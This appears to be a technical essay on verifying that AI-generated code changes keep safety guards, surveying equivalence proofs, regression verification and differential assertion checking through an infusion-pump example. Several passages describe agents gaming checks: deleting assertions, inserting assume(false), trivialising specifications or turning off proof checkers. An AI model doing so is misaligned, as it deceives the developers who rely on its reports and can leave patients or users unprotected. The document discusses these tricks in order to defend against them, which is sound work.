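George Necula's *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (2000) describes an early system of this kind, which he built for GCC, a widely used C compiler. The system compared the program before and after each stage of optimisation and tried to prove that its meaning had not changed. It had no information from GCC about what each stage had changed, so it used heuristics to match the parts of the two versions. Necula tried it on large programs, including GCC itself and the Linux kernel, and reported that building it took about as much effort as building one compiler stage.

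This approach suits AI-written changes because the check does not depend on how the new code was written. An unreliable language model is acceptable if a trustworthy checker examines every result.

Alive2 is the leading checker for LLVM, a set of compiler components used for C, Rust and other languages. It relies on an SMT solver, which can time out on complicated arithmetic. It also checks loops for only a fixed number of rounds, so it can miss a difference that appears later.

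*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Trivet, a tool meant to overcome these limits. Trivet uses Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

Trivet tries to prove that the two versions behave alike and, at the same time, to find an input on which they differ. It splits the proof into cases, settles the routine ones and passes the rest to GPT-5.5. The model also generates a candidate input on which the versions might differ. Lean checks the model's output in both cases. Trivet also rejects a proof if the model has changed the claim, left a gap or added an assumption.

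The researchers tested Trivet on 148 transformations from LLVM's public repository and variations of them. Trivet proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. It reached no verdict on the remaining one, which replaced a loop that adds $x$ to a total $n$ times with the multiplication $x \times n$. The arithmetic is right, but the two versions differ if $n$ is 0 and $x$ is what LLVM calls a poison value, such as the ill-defined result of an overflow. In that case, the loop never uses $x$ and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison. None of the inputs the model proposed exposed this difference.

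With a limit of two hours per transformation, Trivet proved all 30 of the valid transformations that both tools could handle, and Alive2 proved 20. The researchers had chosen half of the 30 because they were hard for Alive2, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. On the easier half, Alive2 took less than a second per case, while Trivet typically took about eight minutes.

Trivet handles only whole-number operations and one simple form of loop. It could check a change to the pump's cap, but it has no model of memory, so it could not check a change to a guard that stops a program from writing outside a block of memory.

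### Keeping the proof small

A developer usually changes a few procedures in a large program. Regression verification uses the similarity between the old and new versions to avoid analysing all the unchanged code. Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman developed the method for C programs and describe it in *Regression Verification* (2013).

Suppose the pump's software caps the request and then calls a long procedure, $f$, that converts the dose to millilitres. If $f$ is the same in both versions, the tool can replace it with an uninterpreted function. This is a symbol about which the solver knows only that equal inputs give equal outputs. When a programmer rewrites the cap without changing its effect, the solver has to prove

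$$f(\min(r, 50)) = f(50 \text{ if } r > 50 \text{ else } r).$$

The inputs to $f$ are equal for every request, so the outputs must be too, and the solver doesn't need to analyze the body of $f$. Godlin and Strichman work upwards from the procedures that call no others. Once they have proved that a procedure's two versions match, they can replace both with the same symbol when they check its callers.

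A proof obtained this way holds for the real $f$, but a reported difference may be a false alarm. Suppose $f$ is the motor driver, which has its own 50-unit cap. Deleting the software's cap changes the input to $f$ from 50 to 51. The driver delivers 50 units either way, but the solver reports a difference because its model of $f$ leaves out the driver's cap. This false alarm would be useful because it shows that one of the two caps is gone.

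### Contracts written by a language model

Charalambous and colleagues instead replace the old version of a procedure with a contract, which states what the procedure needs from its callers, which data it may change, and what it guarantees in return. Programmers rarely write such contracts, so the researchers had language models propose them.

The checking tool ESBMC first tests whether the old code satisfies the proposed contract. If it does not, the model receives a counterexample and tries again. ESBMC then compares the new code with the accepted contract. A wrong contract fails the first check, so it can't lead to a false proof. A contract that is true but too vague can cause a false alarm. For example, "the dose is at most 50" is true of the pump's old code, but it allows a dose of 35 for a request of 20. The new code delivers 20, so the tool reports a difference that isn't real.

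The contract has to be precise only about what the caller uses. In one example, a procedure shrinks a box but mistakenly leaves its height unchanged, and the new version corrects this. The caller reads only the width, so a contract about the width is enough to show that the correction does not affect that caller.

The same freedom could hide the removal of a guard. Suppose the pump's dosing procedure also sets a warning flag when a request exceeds 50. If the caller being checked reads only the dose, the contract need not mention the flag, and a change that stops the procedure from setting it could pass the check.

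To find out whether the method ever certifies two different programs as equivalent, the researchers used 272 pairs of small C programs from a public benchmark. They first ran ESBMC without contracts, then added contracts for the pairs it could not decide:

| | Pairs decided | Correct | False alarms | Missed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without contracts | 70 | 56 | 14 | 0 |
| With contracts from Opus 4.8 | 105 | 65 | 40 | 0 |
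| With contracts from Kimi K2.6 | 106 | 67 | 39 | 0 |
| With contracts from Qwen3.6-27B | 102 | 63 | 38 | 1 |

Some of the alarms counted as false were correct, because the benchmark wrongly labels nine pairs as equivalent. Even with contracts, though, the method left more than 60% of the pairs undecided.

The contracts also helped only with finding differences, not with proving equivalence. With those from Opus 4.8, the tool decided 35 more pairs and reported a difference in every one. Nine of these reports were correct and 26 were false alarms. The contracts would therefore help a developer who wants to catch lost guards and is willing to check many false alarms, but not one who wants to approve harmless refactoring automatically.

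The researchers dispute that the one missed difference counts as a difference, because the two versions behave alike on every input where the old one finishes running. Their guarantee covers only inputs on which both versions finish, so it may not catch the removal of a guard against endless loops. For example, the debloating tools removed the argument check from `uniq`, which made the program loop forever, and a proof of this kind could accept that change.

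### Faster programs with proofs

Instead of relying on tests to check an optimised program, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, require a proof. Their coding agent looks for a faster version $f'$ of a function $f$ and must also prove in Lean that

$$\forall x:\ f(x) = f'(x).$$

If the agent deletes the pump's cap, there is no proof that the old and new code behave alike, however much time the deletion saves. Lean checks each proof in a fresh copy of the project, so the agent can't change the original function to match its new one.

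The agent can still make large changes. One function searched for the longest increasing sequence in a list by trying every combination, so its running time grew exponentially with the list's length. The agent replaced the search with a table of partial results, which made the function more than 4,000 times as fast. To prove the two versions equivalent, it had to show that every lookup in the table gives the answer the original search would have found.

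The researchers first gave the agent 189 small Lean functions. It produced a faster version with a valid proof for 156 of them (83%), including 21 that needed a second attempt. The median speed-up across all 189 was about 12%. For the other 33, the agent found no version that was both faster and proved. These failures are safe because the project keeps the original function.

These proofs covered only the inputs that each task defined as valid, so they would not prevent the agent from deleting a check for invalid input.

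The researchers also describe how an agent could use code that is correct only for certain inputs. Let $g$ be a fast function that matches $f$ whenever a condition $C$ is true. The agent can then build

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } C(x) \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

which matches $f$ on every input. For the pump, let $C$ mean that the request is at most 50. The fast function can skip the cap, and the original function still handles larger requests. But Ye and colleagues note that if callers guarantee $C$, the agent can use $g$ alone. That deletes the cap, with a valid proof that nothing changes for requests up to 50. The cap was there in case a caller broke that guarantee.

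### From real programs to Lean and back

Few real applications are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues had agents translate existing C, C++, Go and Rust programs into it. They optimised 17 of the translated programs and produced 92 faster functions, each with a proof. The optimised programs ran faster than the unoptimised translations in 47 of 51 scenarios, by about 12% on average across all 51. They were still roughly seven times slower than the original programs, mainly because the Lean translations were slow to begin with.

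The proofs show that one Lean version behaves like another, but only tests compare the Lean versions with the original programs. Across 40 translated programs, the translations passed 16,345 of the 18,642 hidden tests that the originals passed, or 88%. If a translation loses a guard, later versions proved equivalent to it will lack the guard too, because the proofs use the translation as the reference. The proofs also leave out input and output, such as writing to a file or contacting another computer, because Lean does not define what those operations do.

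Researchers sometimes call a translation validated without having proved that it behaves like the original. *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for translations from Go to Rust whose outputs match those of the original code on the inputs in the unit tests.

*ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies proofs to the translation itself. The system it describes uses reusable rules to translate Fortran, an older language still common in scientific software, into Python. A proof about a rule covers every place where the system uses that rule in the way the proof assumes.

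One rejected rule replaced Fortran's rounding function with the one in NumPy, a Python library. Both round 2.25 and 1.5 to 2, but Fortran rounds 2.5 up to 3, while NumPy rounds it to 2, the nearest even number. The model found this counterexample, Lean confirmed it, and the researchers' system replaced the rule with a correct one. In a program for simulating materials, the wrong rule had changed three results from −4 to 4.

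The researchers recorded 188 audits of rules. Of these, 121 ended in a proof, though 41 of those proofs depended on extra conditions. The other 67 audits were incomplete or needed further assumptions. Every proof relies on mathematical descriptions of Fortran and Python, which a language model drafted. Human experts reviewed the descriptions because Lean can't check whether they match the real languages.

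The rounding example shows how a description can be incomplete. The proof for the corrected rule treats numbers as exact, but computers store most fractions approximately. Claude Opus 5.5 suggested rounding by adding 0.5 and then rounding down, which is correct for positive numbers in exact arithmetic. On a computer, this fails for the largest number below 0.5, because the sum is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as 1, and the method returns 1 instead of 0. A proof about exact positive numbers would accept the faulty method.

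### Asking a language model to judge

Because proofs are difficult, some tools use a language model to judge whether two versions are equivalent. *MATCHFIXAGENT* (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) presents one that checks translations between programming languages. A model compares aspects of the two versions, such as control flow and error handling. A coding agent then writes and runs tests to look for differences, and another agent gives the final verdict.

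The researchers tested MatchFixAgent on 2,219 pairs of functions from 24 projects, mostly using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It gave a verdict on 99.2% of the pairs, compared with 71.6% for earlier tools, which mostly rely on tests. When both gave a verdict, they agreed 72.8% of the time. The researchers reviewed 145 of the disagreements by hand and found that MatchFixAgent was right in 60.7% of them and the earlier tool in the rest.

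Even when MatchFixAgent and the earlier tool agreed, both were wrong in 4 of 110 reviewed cases. In one of them, the original function ignored missing words, while the translation returned an error.

If these samples are representative, MatchFixAgent was right about

$$0.728 \times 0.964 + 0.272 \times 0.607 \approx 87\%$$

of the time when both tools gave a verdict. This is only a rough estimate, because the researchers sampled a few cases from each project instead of drawing from all cases equally. A newer model would probably do better.

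Wrong verdicts most often came from hallucination, where the model's output included false claims about the code. In a proof-based tool, such a claim would normally leave the proof incomplete, and the checker would reject the proof.

MatchFixAgent also has a shortcut that could make a lost guard harder to notice. To save money, it skips the model's comparison of control flow if the two versions have similar enough structures. Deleting one `if` statement from a function that contains several may barely reduce the measured similarity. The later tests and the other comparisons could still reveal the loss, but the researchers did not test deleted guards separately.

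The four approaches answer different questions, so their success rates are not directly comparable:

| Study | What decides | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Proof or counterexample checked by Lean | 148 compiler transformations | 147 settled |
| Charalambous and colleagues | ESBMC, with contracts from a model | 272 pairs of C programs | 102–106 decided, with 38–40 false alarms |
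| Ye and colleagues | Proof checked by Lean | 189 Lean functions | 156 faster versions proved |
| Ibrahimzada and colleagues | A language model's judgement, aided by tests | 2,219 translated functions | 99.2% given a verdict, roughly 87% of them right |

A model's judgement covers far more kinds of code than current proofs do. It is useful for finding suspicious changes, but a verdict of "equivalent" is not strong enough evidence to skip reviewing a change that affects a guard.

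### When a correct transformation removes a guard

A proof can be valid and the new program can still be less safe. In 2009, the Linux kernel had a vulnerability of this kind in its tun driver, which lets programs create virtual network devices. The relevant lines were:

```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

The variable `tun` holds the memory address of a device's data, or the null address, 0, if there is no device. The second line is a guard that returns an error if the address is null. But the first line has already read some of the device's data through that address, and reading through a null address is undefined behaviour in C.

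GCC deleted the guard. By the rules of C, this was correct for every value of `tun`:

- **If `tun` is not null,** the guard does nothing, so the program behaves the same without it.
- **If `tun` is null,** the old program's behaviour is undefined from the first line onwards. It allows anything, including continuing without the guard.

The new program therefore refines the old one, and a translation validator that follows the rules of C would accept the change.

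Ordinary tests would probably have missed it as well. Address 0 normally contains no usable memory, so the first line crashes whether or not the guard is there. But under some configurations an attacker could place their own data at address 0. The first line would then succeed, and only the guard would stop the kernel from treating the attacker's data as a real device. Without the guard, a local user could gain extra privileges (CVE-2009-1897).

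The kernel's developers moved the read below the guard. They also began compiling the kernel with a GCC option that keeps such checks. With that option, GCC can no longer assume that an address is valid just because the program has used it, so it may not delete the guard.

The Rust compiler removed Bun's repeated checks in a similar way, by relying on a promise that Bun's code had broken.

### Protections that leave the result unchanged

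A compiler can also remove a protection from a program that has no undefined behaviour. Suppose a function decrypts a message with a secret key, overwrites the key in memory with zeros, and returns the message. Nothing reads those zeros afterwards. An optimisation called dead store elimination removes writes that nothing reads, so the compiler may delete the line that erases the key.

Both versions return the same message for any given input, so they are equivalent, and no test of the returned message can detect the change. But after the change, the key stays in memory until something overwrites it, and another bug that leaks memory could reveal it.

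In *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (2015), Vijay D'Silva, Mathias Payer and Dawn Song show that several standard optimisations with formal proofs of correctness can violate a program's security. The proofs describe the state of the program but not the state of the machine that runs it. Under C's rules, a local variable no longer exists once its function returns, so whatever remains in its memory does not count as part of the program's behaviour.

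In effect, the proof compares only what an observer can see within the chosen description of the language. Writing $\text{obs}$ for that visible part, it shows that

$$\forall x \in X:\ \text{obs}(P(x)) = \text{obs}(P'(x)).$$

If a protection affects only something outside $\text{obs}$, its removal leaves the equation true. Several kinds of safety-relevant code can fall into this gap:

| Protection | What the proof would have to represent |
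|---|---|
| The null check in the tun driver | What the machine does after reading address 0 |
| Erasing a secret key | What remains in memory after the function returns |
| A lock between threads | The different orders in which threads can run |
| A record of failed logins | What the program writes to its log |
| A password check that always takes the same time | How long the program runs |

The last example is a particular risk for tools that reward speed. A simple password check compares two strings and stops at the first character that differs. An attacker can work out from the time it takes how many characters were right, so careful programmers compare every character even after a mismatch. An agent could make the careful version faster by stopping early and prove that the new code always gives the same answer as the old, which would count as a success under the rule Ye and colleagues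 use.

Programmers can sometimes write a protection so that the proof covers it. C treats writes to data marked `volatile` as visible behaviour, so a compiler must keep them even if nothing reads the result. The 2023 C standard also added `memset_explicit`, a function intended to erase secrets. An equivalence checker that follows the same rules should reject a change that deletes such a write. C has no comparable way to require that a function always take the same time, so protecting the slow password check requires a separate check on timing.

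## What can be checked when the change is meant to alter behaviour?

Developers can't use an equivalence proof to approve a bug fix or a new feature. *Differential Assertion Checking* (Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues, 2013) points out that most software changes alter behaviour, including some that developers call refactoring. A project can instead name the properties that must survive a change and check only those.

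Suppose the infusion pump delivers whole units and drops any fraction, so a request for 10.6 units gives 10. The engineers want it to round to the nearest unit, which would give 11. The old line is `dose = min(int(requested), 50)`, where `int` drops the fraction. The right fix replaces `int` with `round`. A careless fix might rewrite the line as `dose = round(requested)` and lose the cap:

| Version | Request 10.6 | Request 50.6 | Request 80 |
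|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Right fix | 11 | 50 | 50 |
| Careless fix | 11 | 51 | 80 |

An equivalence checker rejects both fixes because both give a different result from the old version at 10.6. A test of the new rounding at 10.6 passes on both. Only checking the property "the dose never exceeds 50" distinguishes the two fixes.

Checking a property can also reveal a loss of protection when the guard is still there. Suppose the old pump refuses a request if `int(requested) > 50` and otherwise delivers `int(requested)`. A fix that changes only the second `int` to `round` leaves the guard unchanged. But if someone requests 50.6 units, the guard still computes 50 and allows the request, and the pump delivers 51.

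### Differential assertion checking

An assertion inside a program states a condition that must be true whenever execution reaches that point, such as `assert dose <= 50`. Proving that no input can ever violate it may require detailed information about everything the program interacts with. Differential assertion checking is less demanding. It searches for an input on which the old version satisfies a stated property and the new version violates it:

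$$\exists x \in X:\ \varphi(x, P(x)) \land \neg\varphi(x, P'(x)).$$

Lahiri and colleagues added this check to SymDiff, a tool for comparing programs. It works as follows:

1. The tool gives each version a variable called `ok`, which starts as true. It replaces every assertion with an instruction that sets `ok` to false if the condition fails.
2. It runs both versions on the same symbolic input, an unknown that stands for every possible value.
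3. It assumes that the old version finishes with `ok` still true.
4. A solver looks for a value on which the new version finishes with `ok` false.

For the careless fix, with $r$ for the request, $d$ for the old dose and $d'$ for the new one, the solver's conditions are

$$d = \min(\lfloor r \rfloor, 50), \qquad d' = \text{round}(r), \qquad d \leq 50, \qquad d' > 50.$$

A request of 50.6 satisfies all four conditions. With the right fix, $d'$ is $\min(\text{round}(r), 50)$, which can't exceed 50, so no request satisfies them, and the solver can prove this.

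Loops are harder because they can repeat any number of times. The tool combines each pair of matching loops into one procedure and guesses simple relations between them, such as a counter being equal in both versions or never larger in the new one. It discards any guess that it can't prove using the others, and repeats this until it can prove every remaining guess.

One of the researchers' examples comes from the mail program Sendmail. The old code writes incoming characters into a block of memory without checking whether the block is full. The fixed code returns to the start of the block when it reaches the limit, so the two versions behave differently on long messages. The tool still proved that the new version makes no unsafe memory access on any input the old version handled safely. It proved the same for six other small examples, though for one of them someone had to supply an extra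 fact by hand.

These proofs show that a fix did no new harm of the specified kind, but they don't show that it worked, because a fix that changed nothing would also pass.

The check can also detect a mistake in a guard. Two versions of a text-copying function differ only in whether they read the next character before or after checking the size limit. When the researchers treated the version that reads first as the new one, the tool found a counterexample without anyone having to specify which addresses are valid. If the size is 0 and the source address is invalid, the new version reads from that address and the old one does not.

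### How many warnings does the comparison remove?

Lahiri and colleagues also checked 127 altered versions of seven C programs for one kind of error, using memory through a null address. They compared an ordinary check of the new version alone with three forms of the differential check:

| Check | Versions with warnings |
|---|---|
| New version alone | 110 |
| Differential, with no shortcuts about called procedures | 50 |
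| Differential, assuming called procedures cause no errors | 22 |
| Differential, assuming called procedures behave as before | 22 |

The last two checks produce fewer warnings but can miss real errors. All the checks examined only two iterations of each loop, so they could also miss errors that appear in later iterations.

Many of the 50 warnings were probably false alarms, because these checks examine one procedure at a time and may consider inputs that the rest of the program never supplies. In the six smaller programs, the differential check with no shortcuts gave warnings for 35 versions, but a whole-program analysis gave warnings for only 10. The whole-program analysis ran out of memory on the seventh program, which had about 9,000 lines. The researchers confirmed that two of the warnings reflected real errors caused by the changes.

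A false alarm can still be useful. In one of the scheduling programs, the new version lacks a check that rejects priorities outside the allowed range. The tool reported that a later line might use a null address. Lahiri and colleagues classify this warning as false because another procedure always supplies a valid address there. But the warning arises only for invalid priorities, which the old version rejected before reaching that line. A developer who investigated the warning could have found the missing check, even though the property being verified did not concern priorities.

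### Carrying over the old program's assumptions

Static checkers often give warnings because they lack information about what outside code will do. If a library function might return nothing, the checker has to allow for that, even if the program has relied on getting a result for years.

*Verification Modulo Versions* (Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that reduces these warnings. The tool infers what must have been true of the outside code in every run where the old program's assertions held. It adds these conditions to the new version as assumptions and then checks the new version alone.

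Suppose the pump's software asserts that the dose is at most 50, and the request comes from a keypad whose code the tool can't see. If the old software had a cap, the assertion held whatever the keypad sent, so the tool infers no limit on the keypad, and deleting the cap produces a warning. But if the old software had no cap and relied on the keypad never to send more than 50, the tool assumes that this limit still holds. It then gives no warning, even if the hospital has replaced the keypad with one that accepts 80.

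The researchers call these necessary conditions because the old program could not have run correctly without them. A sufficient condition would guarantee that the old program ran correctly. If the new version fails even when such a condition holds, it requires more from its surroundings than the old one did, so sufficient conditions are better for finding new faults. The researchers implemented only necessary conditions, partly because good sufficient ones are harder to infer.

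The researchers tested the tool on three C# projects, using versions about three months apart. The number of warnings for the new versions fell from 826 to 226. They eliminated the remaining 226 in a couple of hours by adding 153 contracts and other annotations, and found some bugs in the process. Developers who had never used the tool would probably take longer.

On a larger Microsoft code base, the method removed 568 warnings about changed code, more than half of the total. The researchers inspected 53 of the remaining warnings in four projects and judged 13 justified, because the new code relied on something the old code had not.

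### Checking only the affected paths

*Difference Verification with Conditions* (Beyer, Jakobs and Lemberger, 2020) uses the old version of a program to decide which parts of the new version to check. A tool first compares the two versions and marks the paths through the new code on which the change might cause a new violation. A verifier then examines only those paths. The method works with many existing verifiers.

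The original comparison marked every path that contained changed code. *Incorporating Data Dependencies and Properties in Difference Verification with Conditions* (Jakobs and Pollandt, 2023) also traces whether the change can affect an assertion. In its example, a function should return the negative of a number's absolute value. A fix corrects the result for negative numbers, but the only assertion is in the branch for positive numbers, where the function recalculates the result. The fix can't affect that assertion, so the verifier has nothing to examine.

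The tests covered more than 10,000 artificial pairs of programs and 3,936 pairs of Linux device driver versions. In 1,676 cases, the newer comparison proved by itself that the change introduced no new violation, while the older one did so in 75.

The method raised one verifier's proofs on the driver pairs from 2,595 to 2,685, but lowered another's from 3,931 to 3,618, mainly because the comparison ran out of time. None of the new driver versions broke the rules, so these results show how often the method can approve a harmless change but not how often it would catch a missing guard. The artificial pairs did include violations, and one verifier approved ten faulty programs, apparently because of a bug in the verifier.

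A change can affect a guard without editing it, so selecting the affected code takes some care. Gyori, Lahiri and Partush (2016) note in *Interprocedural Semantic Change-Impact Analysis using Equivalence Relations* that a procedure can be equivalent in both versions but behave differently because its callers now pass it different values. Their method lists the statements that a change can affect. On 322 real changes, its lists were on average 35% shorter than those from a standard analysis, which would leave reviewers with fewer guards to recheck.

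Each of the three checking methods makes a different use of the old program:

| Method | What it assumes or accepts |
|---|---|
| Differential assertion checking | If the old version violated the property on some input, the new version may do so too |
| Verification modulo versions | Outside code still does whatever the old version needed it to do |
| Difference verification | Violations that the old version already had on the same input need no further check |

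Like an equivalence proof, these checks do not detect that the old program already lacked a guard, so a project should also check the old program for missing guards at least once.

### When the change deletes the property

All three methods look for violated assertions, so they can miss a removed guard if the change also deletes the assertion. In differential assertion checking, the new version's `ok` starts as true, and only an assertion can make it false. If the agent deletes both the pump's cap and `assert dose <= 50`, the new version passes the check no matter what dose it delivers.

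Something similar affected Logozzo and colleagues' results. They found that their method had removed some warnings about changed code because developers had deleted the lines containing the assertions. They don't say how many of the 568 this explains. Some of the deletions may have been sensible, but a missing assertion is not evidence that the new code is safe.

An agent can also disable a check by adding code. Many verifiers accept a statement called `assume`, which restricts the check to runs where a given condition is true. Since no run can satisfy `assume(false)`, the verifier ignores everything after that line and reports no violations there.

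A project should therefore store its properties outside the code that the agent edits and have the checking tool insert them into both versions. It should protect the verifier's settings in the same way. As with protected tests, a person should have to approve any change to the properties or settings.

Some experiments already use checks that do not depend on which assertions the developers chose to keep. For the Linux drivers, researchers inserted a check for one of six rules into each version. Lahiri and colleagues' tool inserts its own assertion before every use of a memory address, including any new ones a developer adds.

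Where the tool inserts the property also matters. If the tool checks only the result of the pump's dosing procedure, an agent could add an emergency-dose procedure that the check doesn't cover. Checking the command that runs the motor covers every procedure that uses that command.

### Where do the properties come from?

Somebody has to decide what must stay true after the change. The people who know the pump can quickly write "the dose never exceeds 50", but they may not think of every rule that matters. That rule limits each dose but not the total. If an agent adds a button that repeats the last dose, a patient could receive 50 units five times in an hour and the rule would still hold.

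Tools can also infer properties from the old code. *Formalizing Lightweight Verification of Software Component Composition* (McCamant and Ernst, 2004) describes a technique that does this for software components, to warn developers before they install an incompatible upgrade. *Invariant Diffs* (2019) separates the conditions that two versions share from those that have changed, which could help a reviewer notice that a condition such as "dose ≤ 50" has disappeared.

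But an inferred property may describe a bug. The old pump drops any fraction of a unit, so the dose never exceeds the request. A tool might infer this as a rule, and the rounding fix would then violate it by delivering 11 units for a request of 10.6. A person has to decide which inferred properties are requirements.

A language model can also propose properties, and a project can screen them the way it would screen new security tests. Each property should hold on the current program and fail on a copy without the guard. "The dose is a number" holds on both, so it would not detect the removal of the cap.

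### Can language models prove that new code meets a specification?

If a project has a precise specification, an agent could write a feature and prove that it meets the specification. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this vericoding, in contrast to vibe coding. The researchers gave nine language models formal specifications in three languages, and the models had to write both the code and the proof. The models usually had up to five attempts per task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

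| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |

Dafny and Verus pass much of the reasoning to an SMT solver, whereas in Lean the model has to supply more of the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the models also did worse in Lean because most of the Lean they were trained on was mathematics. Verus is newer than Dafny and requires proofs about details of real machines, such as numbers becoming too large to store.

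These models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. On the simpler task of completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, the best model's success rate rose from 68% to 89% in just over a year. But most of the benchmark's tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, so the rates are weak evidence of how well models would handle large applications.

A valid proof can establish the wrong property if the specification is flawed. The researchers inspected five successful solutions from each combination of language and source. The specification was too weak in about 9% of these cases and poorly translated from the original in another 15%. Some specifications allowed trivial solutions, and the models produced them. About a quarter of the inspected solutions therefore did not prove what the task's designers had intended.

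The specifications came from several sources, including human authors and language models that translated or formalized existing tasks. The sample can't show which source is more reliable, but it does indicate that a specification needs its own review, because the checker only tests whether the code matches it.

Bursuc and colleagues also had to stop models from changing the task. A model could make a specification trivial by replacing the required result with `true`, or use a command that turns off the proof checker. The researchers let each model fill in only certain parts of a file, assembled the rest themselves, and scanned the answers for known tricks. A project could protect its safety properties from an agent in the same way.

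### When is the extra work worthwhile?

The main cost is people's time, since they have to write properties, investigate false alarms and update the properties when requirements change. Let $p$ be the chance that a change removes a particular guard without failing a test, $q$ the chance that the extra check catches it, and $H$ the average harm if it does not. The check is worth its cost $C$ per change if

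$$p \times q \times H > C.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one change in 1,500 removes a guard unnoticed, the check catches 90% of these removals, and each check costs \$20 in staff and computer time. The check pays for itself if a lost guard causes more than about \$33,000 in harm on average. Few guards on debugging messages would meet that threshold, but a cap that prevents a fatal overdose would easily meet it, and so would many guards that protect private records.

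Without a measured value of $p$, a project can't calculate this precisely, but it can still compare guards by how much harm their loss could do. A property also takes less effort per change the longer a project uses it, because people write it once and the tool can check it after every later change.
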